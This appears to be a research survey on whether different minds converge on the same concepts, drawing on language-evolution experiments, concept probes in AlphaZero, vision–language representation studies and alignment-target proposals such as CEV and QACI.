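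Words that covered more pictures were much more likely to reach the next student. Each training set contained 14 of the 27 pictures, so a word for a single picture had a 52 per cent chance of being included. A word for three pictures had a 90 per cent chance, and a word for all nine pictures with horizontal movement was almost certain to be included.

The categories that survived weren't natural latents over the features of the pictures. Every shape appeared in every colour with every kind of movement, so knowing how an object moved gave no information about its shape or colour. But the rules of the language became a natural latent over samples of its use. At the start, 14 labelled pictures gave no information about the labels of the other 13. By the end of the most successful chains, almost any 14 were enough to work out the rest, and someone who knew the rules had nothing more to learn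 from another sample. By passing the language on, the students had created a regularity in human behaviour that an outside observer could discover.

A second experiment used the same pictures, but if a word applied to several of them, the next student saw it with only one, so broad words lost their advantage. The four chains ended with between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, most words came to have separate parts for colour, shape and movement. All the languages in the first experiment had stopped marking colour, so whether a language marked it depended on how people passed the language on as well as on what they saw.

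### How much comes from the learner

If languages adapt to be easy to learn, they adapt to a particular kind of learner. The mathematics makes this precise. Suppose each learner hears some data d from the previous speaker and adopts language h with probability P(h | d), which combines the data with a prior P(h). If the speakers of one generation have language h with probability P(h), the probability that the next learner adopts language h′ is

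Σ P(h) · P(d | h) · P(h′ | d) = Σ P(d) · P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

where the first sum runs over all h and d, and the second over all d. The next generation has the same distribution as the last, and it is simply the prior. As long as learners sometimes switch languages, chains that start elsewhere end up there too. If learners favour sorting things by shape over sorting by colour by 60 to 40, then in the long run 60 per cent of chains will sort by shape, even if they all began with colour.

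In this model, the structure of the world does not affect the languages people end up with. *Language Evolution Can Be Shaped by the Structure of the World* (2014) shows that this result depends on an assumption about how language relates to the world. Without that assumption, learners converge on languages that reflect both the world and their prior. The paper's experiments with people supported this, since the languages that emerged depended on the structure of the meanings people had to express.

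Other work of this type gives evidence both for and against natural abstractions. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews computer simulations in which very different artificial learners, from neural networks to programs that infer explicit grammars, all developed languages that build complex meanings out of parts. The learners converged on how words combine, however, and not on which categories words name. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale and colleagues had people in a similar chain recall sequences one at a time. The sequences became more like language although they had no meanings, which Cornish and colleagues attribute to the way human memory groups items into chunks. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* (Carr, Smith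 and colleagues, 2016) found that shared categories can emerge even when the things people describe vary continuously. Separate, widely shared categories are therefore weak evidence that the world has boundaries in the same places.

All this weakens the inference more if people reshape difficult concepts than if they only discard them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new concepts are natural, and that 90 per cent of the natural ones and 30 per cent of the others are easy to communicate. If people only discarded the difficult ones, 75 per cent of the remaining concepts would be natural, so ease of communication would still be good evidence of naturalness. But the students in the experiments changed the categories they received until they were easy to communicate. If such reshaping made 95 per cent of natural concepts and 85 per cent of the others easy, only 53 per cent of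 the easy ones would be natural, barely more than the original half.

Words like "justice" and "game" have had many generations to change like this, so the fact that people use them easily today is weak evidence that they are natural abstractions. The evidence is stronger for things nobody has had time to reshape, such as snow to someone seeing it for the first time.

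## Concepts learned by a chess program and by models of text and images

Coaches have taught ideas such as "king safety" for generations, so chess players have had time to reshape them until they were easy to pass on, as may have happened with "justice" and "game". A good test of the natural abstraction hypothesis needs a learner that faces the same environment as people but didn't get its concepts from them. If it formed the same ideas, neither human culture nor the human brain could be the reason. Most AI systems learn from what people have written and photographed, so they don't meet this condition. The chess program AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, comes much closer.

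### What would count against the hypothesis

A test is only useful if some result would count as a failure. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that defenders of the hypothesis could explain away almost any case in which two systems form different concepts. They could say that a system has no concept of blue because its camera is black-and-white, or that an islander has no concept of a laptop because there are none in the islander's surroundings.

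Harwood uses a small game to make the same point about memory and goals. The board has 36 squares, each black or white, and the player moves a cursor to flip them. Suppose the player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for every square, but a program that has to be short will group the squares into a top half and a bottom half. If the scoring changes to reward white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle, a short program will group the same squares into 20 on the rim and 16 in the middle.

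If two systems share concepts only when they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts. Harwood calls this the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis".

One defender replied that only the condition about surroundings is necessary. On this view, different senses only delay convergence. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they were capable enough to use them. Different goals and limits shouldn't prevent convergence either, the defender argued, because reasoning that is correct and takes little computation has to use the natural abstractions. The defender accepted that finding no convergence between systems that differ in these ways would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis.

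The defender added that a system's goals must reward general-purpose ability and that the system must achieve it. Narrower systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. These conditions are reasonable, but they let a defender always say that a system without some concept isn't capable enough yet. To prevent this, researchers would have to set the required level of ability before looking at a system's concepts.

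The game is also less damaging than it looks. The squares start out random, so the board has no structure for a player to discover, and the two halves matter only because of the scoring. Another commenter pointed out that if both players used one board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. Finished boards also contain traces of those categories. The two scoring rules require different colours on 18 of the 36 squares, so somebody who saw five random squares could tell which player had produced the board about 98 per cent of the time.

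Another reply in the same discussion frames the hypothesis as a claim about communication, that people understand one another more because they share an environment than because they are alike. To test this, researchers need to keep the environment fixed and change the learner.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero starts with the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings, and improves by playing against itself. The network estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero is trained to win the same game that people play, but its hardware and history are quite different from theirs. It can therefore show whether chess concepts depend on human brains and culture, but not whether a learner with other goals would form them.

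In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network at many points during a million training steps. They treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to each position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 if not. They took some of these rules from Stockfish 8, a chess engine into which programmers had written human chess knowledge, and wrote 116 others themselves.

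They then showed the network positions from a database of human games and recorded the activity z of each of its 20 layers. For each concept they fitted a linear probe, which estimates the concept's value c as a weighted sum of that activity:

c ≈ w · z + b

The fitting adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the network. If the probe gives accurate values for positions it wasn't fitted to, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. McGrath and colleagues fitted probes on at most 100,000 positions per concept and tested them on others. They also applied the same probes to the raw board and to an untrained network, to check that the probe wasn't computing the concepts itself. Many concepts were hard to read from either, but became much easier to read after about 32,000 steps of training, mostly within the network's first ten layers.

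AlphaZero also came to value the pieces much as people do. McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the network's evaluation from how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the values beginners learn. The pieces' total value influenced the evaluation from about step 2,000, while king safety and piece mobility began to matter only after step 8,000.

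AlphaZero never saw a human game, and its training did not reward resemblance to people, so the human concepts found in it are good evidence that some chess concepts come from the game. They are limited evidence about concepts in general, because chess is a small world that people designed, with pieces that are already separate objects. The study also looked mainly for human concepts, so it can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are human. McGrath and colleagues did use an automatic method to break the network's activity into components, but they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

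The match with human concepts also weakened in places as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats at first became easier to read from the network, then harder. In the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score most overestimated White's chances, White could always capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead in the middle of an exchange of pieces, while in Stockfish the search does this instead. If so, two players of the same game can have different concepts because they divide the work of choosing a move differently.

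Identical copies of AlphaZero, trained separately, also came to prefer different moves. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies on the third move, which many experts now consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of more than 85 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply about 90 per cent. The runs differed on this choice, which the game leaves open, but they produced much the same values for the pieces, which the game determines.

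The study didn't test whether chess concepts are natural latents, but one case is easy to check. Suppose the observables are several positions from a stretch of a game with no captures or promotions. Each position shows how many pieces each player has, so the piece count satisfies redundancy exactly. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the positions also share other features, such as blocked pawns. If the observables are instead the two halves of one board, redundancy fails too, because neither half shows which pieces are on the other.

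Being able to read a concept from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, a probe could read information from AlphaZero's early layers about Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which scores how well a side's mix of pieces works together. The probe couldn't read this information from the last layer, and the term had almost no weight in the formula for predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

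### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If some concepts are natural to chess, AlphaZero may also have found ones that people missed, and it should be possible to teach these by example. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such concepts to four grandmasters. This reverses the usual case of loose communication, because people had to learn a machine's concepts without definitions.

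Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a vector v, a list of numbers that picks out a pattern in the network's activity. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered in its search. They looked for a vector, with most of its entries at zero, that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ its activity at the same step of the worse one. The preferred continuation then has at least as much of the pattern at every step, which makes the pattern a candidate for the reason behind AlphaZero's plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

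They then kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

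A novelty test then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidate vectors, leaving fewer than 20 in every 1,000 of the original candidates. The test kept a vector if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. But both sets of patterns came from AlphaZero's network, so a concept that some players already know could count as new because it seldom affects human games in ways that show up in the network's patterns.

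The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

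| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles with this mix of rises, ties and falls would give one of at least about 0.32. Chance would still not easily explain the gain, but the gain would be much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

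The main text does not describe a comparison group of players who studied unrelated positions, so it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and they call the result a proof of concept.

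In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, a few examples were enough to teach it, even though the people who extracted it from the network struggle to put it into words.

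This is some evidence that one mind can learn a concept from a very different one through examples. The grandmasters didn't share AlphaZero's hardware or training, so neither could have given them a shared prior, but they did share the game, which they had spent much of their lives on. We can't tell much from the result about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the selection had already removed nearly all the candidates that were hard to teach. The student used in the selection was also a copy of AlphaZero, so concepts that were easier for people than for the network might never have reached the grandmasters.

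### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Studies of models that learn from text and photographs cover far more everyday concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that such models converge. It proposes that neural networks with different designs, data and goals are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of an ideal world.

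A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. The lists from two networks aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar. For every item i, they found its k nearest neighbours in one network, Nₐ(i), and in the other, N_b(i), and measured the overlap:

score = average over all i of |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both networks. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

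The highest score between language and vision was 0.16. With ten neighbours per item, the models shared between one and two on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for the 1,024 pairs in the test, so the agreement was real but small. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The paper also proves that, in an idealised world where every picture and every description corresponds to exactly one underlying event, certain models that learn which observations occur close together arrive at the same measure of similarity whether they are trained on pictures or text.

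The idealised world contains a natural latent by assumption. The event can always be worked out from either the picture or the description (redundancy), and given the event, neither adds any information about the other (mediation). The proof therefore doesn't explain why real pictures and sentences should share such a latent. Huh and colleagues accept that real observations don't always carry the same information. Words can't convey all of what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. They expect models to agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

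### How much detail the models share

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this limited agreement is mostly about broad categories. A set of only 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so both models will pick those same few as the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car, but that caption will often belong to a different picture.

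Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with up to 15 million items. With ten neighbours, the score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure still worked at that scale. The score between vision and language models held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which again suggests that the two kinds of model agree about broad categories.

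This is a more serious problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than for the claim that "car" is a natural abstraction. If a caption doesn't mention the car's pose, nobody can infer the pose from it, so the pose can't be part of a natural latent over pictures and captions. The broad category "car" can be part of one, because pictures and captions both usually reveal it. Most everyday nouns name categories about this broad.

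Missing information explains only part of the disagreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words and found that agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares all the similarities between items, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement that vision models had with one another. Each kind of model orders the finer details consistently, but differently from the other kind. These results don't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which concerns whether one mind's latent can be computed from another's, because two models could contain the same information about cars and still disagree about which cars are most alike.

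The evidence that better models agree more has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent models, those with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer match vision models more closely. The trend toward closer matching partly continued on older tests of language prediction and common sense. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

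Studies using other measures disagree about whether networks agree more on overall structure or on which items are neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of overall similarity rise with the size of the networks. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods were so large relative to the collection that they were also broad categories. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), which compares language models only with one another, reports strong agreement overall and weaker agreement about close neighbours.

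All these measures face a philosophical objection. Suppose part of a network becomes active for dogs and for foxes seen at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes make a mistake, or it might represent the category "dog or fox at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't solve it. Two networks could therefore score as similar without having the same concept. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses its representations in a task. Schut and colleagues came closer to this when they tested whether a concept improved a student's moves.

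### Why common training data weakens the evidence

Even if these models agreed perfectly, the cause would be uncertain, because they learn from data that people made. People photograph what interests them, usually from a convenient distance and with the main subject near the middle, and they write the captions. Weddings, for example, appear in a great many photographs and texts, so a vision model and a language model would both benefit from a concept of a wedding. The two models could learn it separately, but both would still be learning from people's choices about what to photograph and write about.

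A larger and more varied collection of data would help only partly. Satellite pictures and medical scans show things that no one can see unaided, but people still built the instruments and decided where to point them. Dismissing the evidence for that reason seems too strict, because then no data that people collected could support the hypothesis. An instrument's designers don't determine everything it records, so it is reasonable to give agreement more weight when human categories had less influence on the data.

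The best test of this kind so far uses scientific data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that their representations became more alike as the models improved. People chose which structures to include and how to describe them, and the models share a scientific tradition, but no photographer or caption writer decided how the atoms are arranged. This makes the result better evidence for structure in the world than agreement about captioned photographs, although it concerns atoms and molecules rather than everyday concepts.

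Networks can also resemble one another because of how engineers build them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random settings were more alike than trained ones. Training must have produced some of the similarity among the trained models, since their first layers had almost nothing in common and the agreement appeared only in later layers. But anyone who measures only trained models could mistake similarity caused by their design for evidence that they learned the same concepts. McGrath and colleagues avoided this mistake with AlphaZero by also probing an untrained network.

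*Representation biases* (2025) offers another explanation, that networks may mainly share the features that are easiest to learn. These features can dominate a network's activity, and therefore any measure of similarity, even if they matter little to what the network computes. The paper also allows for a more optimistic possibility, that real constraints push learning systems towards the same representations. The measures of similarity don't distinguish between the two explanations.

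### Shared concepts and reasoning

A concept that is easy to read from a model, or to compare between models, may have little to do with how the model reasons. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models are most alike internally in the layers that process the input, before those that produce an answer. They are also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. The paper concludes that models come to share a way of processing text but not a way of reasoning about it.

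AlphaZero's imbalance term is a similar case. By contrast, Schut and colleagues selected only concepts that changed which moves a student network chose. A concept can therefore be both communicable and used in reasoning, but one doesn't guarantee the other. To test whether a model relies on a concept, researchers can alter the activity that represents it and see whether the model's answers change as they should if it uses the concept.

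## A simulation of Earth working out what it wants

If researchers could find a concept inside an AI and confirm that the AI relies on it, they could try to make that concept the AI's goal. They would still have to choose which concept to use. Nobody can list everything people want, and some of what people want today depends on mistakes they would correct if they could.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field of AI alignment, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as the goal for an advanced AI. Such an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, as far as their wishes then agreed. In one of his examples, a man wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that followed his volition would give him box B despite his choice.

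The man with the boxes lacks only one fact, but someone deciding how much they care about strangers or animals may need years of argument and experience. The obvious way to define what such a person would want is to describe a process of reflection and take its result as the answer.

### A question, an answer and a formula

Tamsin Leake, a co-founder of the research group Orthogonal, has tried to define such a process mathematically. She calls her scheme QACI, for question-answer counterfactual interval. The interval is the time between when a person receives a question and when they record an answer.

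1. Researchers choose a competent and honourable person and give them a file of about a gigabyte of random data, which takes the place of a question.
2. The person records an answer of the same size and signs it, so that only one file can count as the answer.
3. A formula covers every computer program that could have produced the researchers' data about the world, with the weights that Solomonoff induction gives them. In the world that each program generates, the formula locates the event in which the person received the file.
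4. The formula replaces the file with a different question and follows that world onwards. Whatever the person then records is the counterfactual answer.

The random file identifies the event almost perfectly, and only copies of the file could cause confusion. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the chance that an unrelated stretch of data matches the file is one in 2 to the power of eight billion.

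If the person doesn't finish in one interval, they can write down their progress and make it the next question, which goes back to the same person at the same moment. A million week-long intervals would add up to about 19,000 years of work, but nobody would have aged by more than a week. Leake doesn't fix the number of rounds in advance, and the person can also hand over to some other process of reflection. She says somebody could have explained the core of the idea before the industrial revolution, as a way of sending messages to one's past self.

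Eventually the person answers with a utility function, a rule that scores the AI's possible actions. The AI should then choose the action A that maximises

Σ P(M) · U(M, A)

where each M is a hypothesis about the person and their world, P(M) is its probability, and U(M, A) is the score that the person's final answer would give A if M were true. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 40 per cent and gives two actions scores of 10 and 9, while two others have 30 per cent each and both give scores of 0 and 8. An AI that trusted the likeliest hypothesis would take the first action. The sum favours the other action, by 8.4 to 4.

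Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* presents the reasoning as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. Leake and Persson develop the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and say they believe they have filled in most of the critical details. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the AI may need to make only one decision, since it can decide to run again with different inputs. In that sketch, the person in the interval even has to work out how the AI should make decisions.

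QACI starts from one person or a small group, whereas CEV was meant for humanity. Leake replies that a person who wants everyone's values to count can say so in the answer. Much then depends on who that person is. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that alignment researchers are the likely candidates and that people with broad, altruistic values tend to choose that work. This may be true, but people outside the field have reason to want better evidence.

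A fully formal definition can also fail to have a value. Cleo Nardo raises this problem using Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If the person's answer is a formula that can refer to the result of QACI, the person could write "one more than the number this process returns", and no number would fit. Nardo suggests a hierarchy of definitions, each of which can refer only to those below it. Rounds that pass on different notes avoid this contradiction as long as the chain of rounds ends.

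### Results that nobody can compute

Nobody could carry out the steps of QACI, since they include Solomonoff induction. But a result can be definite even if nobody can compute it in full. For example, 7 raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, yet we know its last digit is 1. This is because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of four.

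An AI could reason about a process of reflection in the same way, without running it. It might be nearly certain that people would still want to avoid extinction after a thousand years of thought, but quite unsure how they would want to divide up other solar systems. It could then protect people from extinction and avoid doing anything irreversible with the solar systems. It is unclear how far this would work, because the powers of 7 follow a known cycle and human reflection may have no such shortcut.

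Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* defends describing computations that nobody can run, with an example from chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950, 47 years before a computer beat the world champion, the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play it perfectly. Shannon couldn't build a strong player, but he understood what the task required.

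Shannon's description was complete because the rules of chess are short and everybody knows the starting position. But nobody could supply the starting data for a simulation of Earth, even with a computer powerful enough to run it.

### Bushnaq's proposal

The alignment researcher Lucius Bushnaq suggested a way round this gap in a short 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The process to be specified was the idealised simulation of Earth, which would run until its people had worked out their CEV. Researchers can't write the program that defines this process, but they might manage an English sentence describing it and some faulty simulation code. If the process is a natural abstraction, that could be enough to single it out. Bushnaq compared this to ordering an unfamiliar drink by pointing at it. He suspected the concept was natural, partly because people can explain it to one another so easily.

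Leake was doubtful, since she had made QACI fully formal so that it would mean the same thing to any AI. She asked whether Bushnaq's goal amounted to "the simplest concept that fits this English description", with "natural" as another word for "simple". Bushnaq answered that researchers would search the AI's internals for its representation of what the sentence and the code describe, and direct the AI's values at it.

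Mathematically, the simplest latent can differ from the natural one. A constant is the simplest latent, but the natural latent over glasses of the same drink is the recipe, which is much more complicated. A search for the simplest match to a description could therefore return something cruder than the speaker meant.

Another commenter objected that an AI might predict people accurately by simulating physics at a low level, without ever using a human concept such as "strawberry". The commenter added that even if two minds have equivalent latents, the equivalence might leave out details of how people reflect that matter for CEV, especially in situations very different from any the two minds have observed.

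Bushnaq narrowed the proposal in his reply. He wrote that the AI needs to share what researchers mean by starting a physics simulation from the state of Earth at a particular moment, but not the details of what a CEV is. The commenter agreed that this seemed much more tractable.

The narrower claim is easier to defend. It doesn't require a very different mind to share human ideas of justice, which the previous examples gave little reason to expect, because the people in the simulation supply those ideas. The objection about strawberries is also much weaker, because a mind that predicts things by simulating physics has to start its simulations from some state. But the claim covers only the beginning of the process. The AI must also know when the simulation ends and which part of the final state counts as the answer.

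### The frictionless plane

Scientists often communicate easily about things that don't exist. Physics students, for example, soon get used to the frictionless plane. A block sliding down a real 30-degree slope accelerates at a rate that depends on the coefficient of friction, which measures how strongly the two surfaces resist sliding.

| Coefficient of friction | Acceleration (metres per second squared) |
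|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 4.9 |

Philosophers of science call this Galilean idealisation, after Galileo, who studied motion by setting aside friction and air resistance. The scientist leaves out a complication on purpose and can put it back later. The idea of a frictionless plane has a precise meaning because real planes can approach it, and the acceleration approaches 4.9 m/s² whether someone polishes the slope, oils it or blows air under the block. Two students who understand "frictionless plane" differently can discover their disagreement by measuring a few smooth slopes.

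Some limits depend on the approach. For every positive x, x⁰ is 1 and 0ˣ is 0. Both expressions become 0⁰ when x reaches zero, but as x shrinks toward zero, the limit of the first is 1 and the limit of the second is 0. Asking for "the" limit is therefore not a definite question until the approach is specified.

"As long as it needs to reflect" may be a phrase of this kind. The people on the copied Earth could get more time by living longer, by continuing for many more generations, or by starting again each week with notes from the week before, but nobody knows whether these methods would lead to the same conclusions. People who live for ten thousand years might come to value very different things from people who never live past the first week. We also have no series of real cases that comes close to the ideal. Some societies have debated slavery or the treatment of animals for centuries and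 changed their minds, but this doesn't show whether another ten thousand years would bring them to a settled view.

### Five parts of the idea

The idealised simulation has an initial state, laws for how that state changes, a way to isolate it from everything outside, a rule for when to stop, and a way to read the result. People could agree on some of these but not others. There seems to be no survey of this, so the judgements that follow are this report's own and are based on argument alone.

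The initial state is the easiest part to share. In *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024), a talk on a different subject, a physicist asks the audience to suppose that someone has removed Earth from the universe, stopped it in time and given it to infinitely clever scientists. Few listeners would need to ask what "Earth" meant. Nobody knows the position of every atom, but people can refer to Earth's state as "whatever the state is", much as they use the word "dog" without knowing most of what dogs have in common. "At one moment" is also precise enough. According to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, but for an observer on Earth and one at rest relative to the Sun, the disagreement across the whole planet is about four millionths of a second.

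A very different mind would probably also divide the world so that "the contents of this region" is easy to express. In *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, a defender of natural abstractions responds to the worry that minds might choose different variables by arguing that physical influences are local, so it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. This is a good reason to expect agreement on regions, though two people might still disagree about whether Earth's state includes the satellites or the Moon.

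People would mostly agree on the laws of change too, because they would say "physics". They don't have to know the laws fully, since "physics" can refer to whatever the laws are. Physicists broadly suppose that a computer with enough information about the present could work out the future value of anything measurable. But quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. A simulation could follow every possible outcome at once or use random numbers to choose one, and people who had discussed such a simulation might never have considered which they meant.

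There would be less agreement about isolation. An Earth cut off from everything would lose the Sun, and its people would freeze before they finished reflecting. Most people would add sunlight without being asked, but they would disagree more about whether to stop an asteroid, an epidemic or a nuclear war. The copied Earth also contains AI companies, and one of them might build a dangerous AI before anybody has worked out what humanity wants. Leake partly avoids this, because the user in QACI can keep returning to the original moment as long as each interval is fairly short. A simulation that runs continuously lacks this protection. If its designers intervene to keep people safe, they also influence what those people come to want. One critic of CEV has pointed out that we have no theory of what makes a person able to become wiser, or of what surroundings they would need. Without such a theory,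 designers could try to protect the copied Earth in very different ways.

"Until it has worked out what it wants" is a poor stopping rule because it could mean that everybody agrees, that a majority agrees, or that people haven't changed their minds for a thousand years. A fixed date would be clear but arbitrary. Specifying one second within a million years takes about 45 bits, far fewer than specifying the state of Earth, but no fact about human values determines which second to choose. The program could instead wait for a signal, such as a specially marked file, but it might then run forever if nobody produced the file, or stop early if one faction gained control of it.

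The designers would also have to decide where in the final state to look for the answer, and whose answer counts as Earth's. In QACI, one person signs a file. Yudkowsky's CEV uses the wishes that people agree on, but people who accept this could still disagree about how much agreement is enough. If the answer is in English, someone must interpret it, and could misinterpret it in ways that a mathematical utility function would avoid.

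An example with invented numbers shows how this can escape notice. Suppose two people who have discussed the idea would give compatible answers 95 per cent of the time about the initial state, 90 per cent about the laws, 50 per cent about isolation, 30 per cent about stopping and 30 per cent about reading. If these are independent, they have the same complete process in mind only about 4 per cent of the time. They would still feel they understood each other, because conversations about the idea rarely go beyond Earth, a computer and plenty of time. Researchers could test this by asking people to fill in the missing parts separately before discussing them.

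### Three sets of observables

Neither Bushnaq nor the people who replied to him worked through the mediation and redundancy conditions, so the analysis here is also new. Its result depends on which observables we choose.

Suppose first that the observables are complete records of simulations that people have run, such as weather forecasts, models of colliding galaxies and virtual crash tests. Each record contains the program, the starting data and the output. As with dogs, the general features of simulations are approximately redundant over large random batches of records but not over single records. Any large batch shows that a simulation has a starting state and a rule that the computer applies repeatedly. Mediation requires a much fuller latent, which includes how common each kind of simulation is and which equations it uses.

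The idea of starting a simulation from the real state of something is part of this latent because it recurs in so many records. A weather forecast, for example, starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's actual state at a given hour. This supports Bushnaq's narrower claim, at least for an AI that has to predict human programs. The evidence is weaker for minds in general because people wrote all the programs.

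However, the test doesn't cover the whole concept, because none of the records shows a planet of people reflecting until they know what they want. A listener has to combine several concepts to get from ordinary simulations to the idealised one, and a combination of natural concepts need not be natural. For example, anyone can understand "the total weight of all dogs born on a Tuesday" because it combines familiar concepts grammatically, but hardly any mind would form it unprompted. The idealised simulation may be easy to explain because it, too, combines familiar concepts.

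This weakens the argument that the simulation is a natural abstraction, but Bushnaq's proposal may not need it to be one. It could be enough for the AI to share the component concepts and combine them as people do. The second requirement matters because people don't always combine concepts in a regular way. A toy elephant isn't an elephant, whereas a simulated calculation is a calculation. "A simulated Earth" could mean a computer game with a blue planet in it, so a listener has to know that the speaker wants a simulation detailed enough for its people to think.

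People's descriptions of the idea are a second set of observables. Suppose that several thousand people who have heard of the simulation each write a paragraph about it, and someone divides the paragraphs at random into two large batches. Either batch would show the usual version, in which a computer copies Earth, runs the copy forward and finds out what its people want. A single paragraph would often be enough to show this. A latent containing only the usual version would fail mediation, because paragraphs by people who read the same forum would also share phrases and details from that forum. A latent that also included how common each phrase and detail was would nearly satisfy both conditions over the two batches, for the same reasons as "what English speakers call blue".

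But a latent about descriptions of a simulation isn't yet a definition of one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the paragraphs don't mention when to stop, 10 per cent propose a vote and 10 per cent propose a council of experts. These proportions can be estimated from either batch, so they are part of the latent, but they don't determine a stopping rule because people haven't decided on one. An AI could learn the latent perfectly, including everything people agreed on, and still have no complete process to use as a goal.

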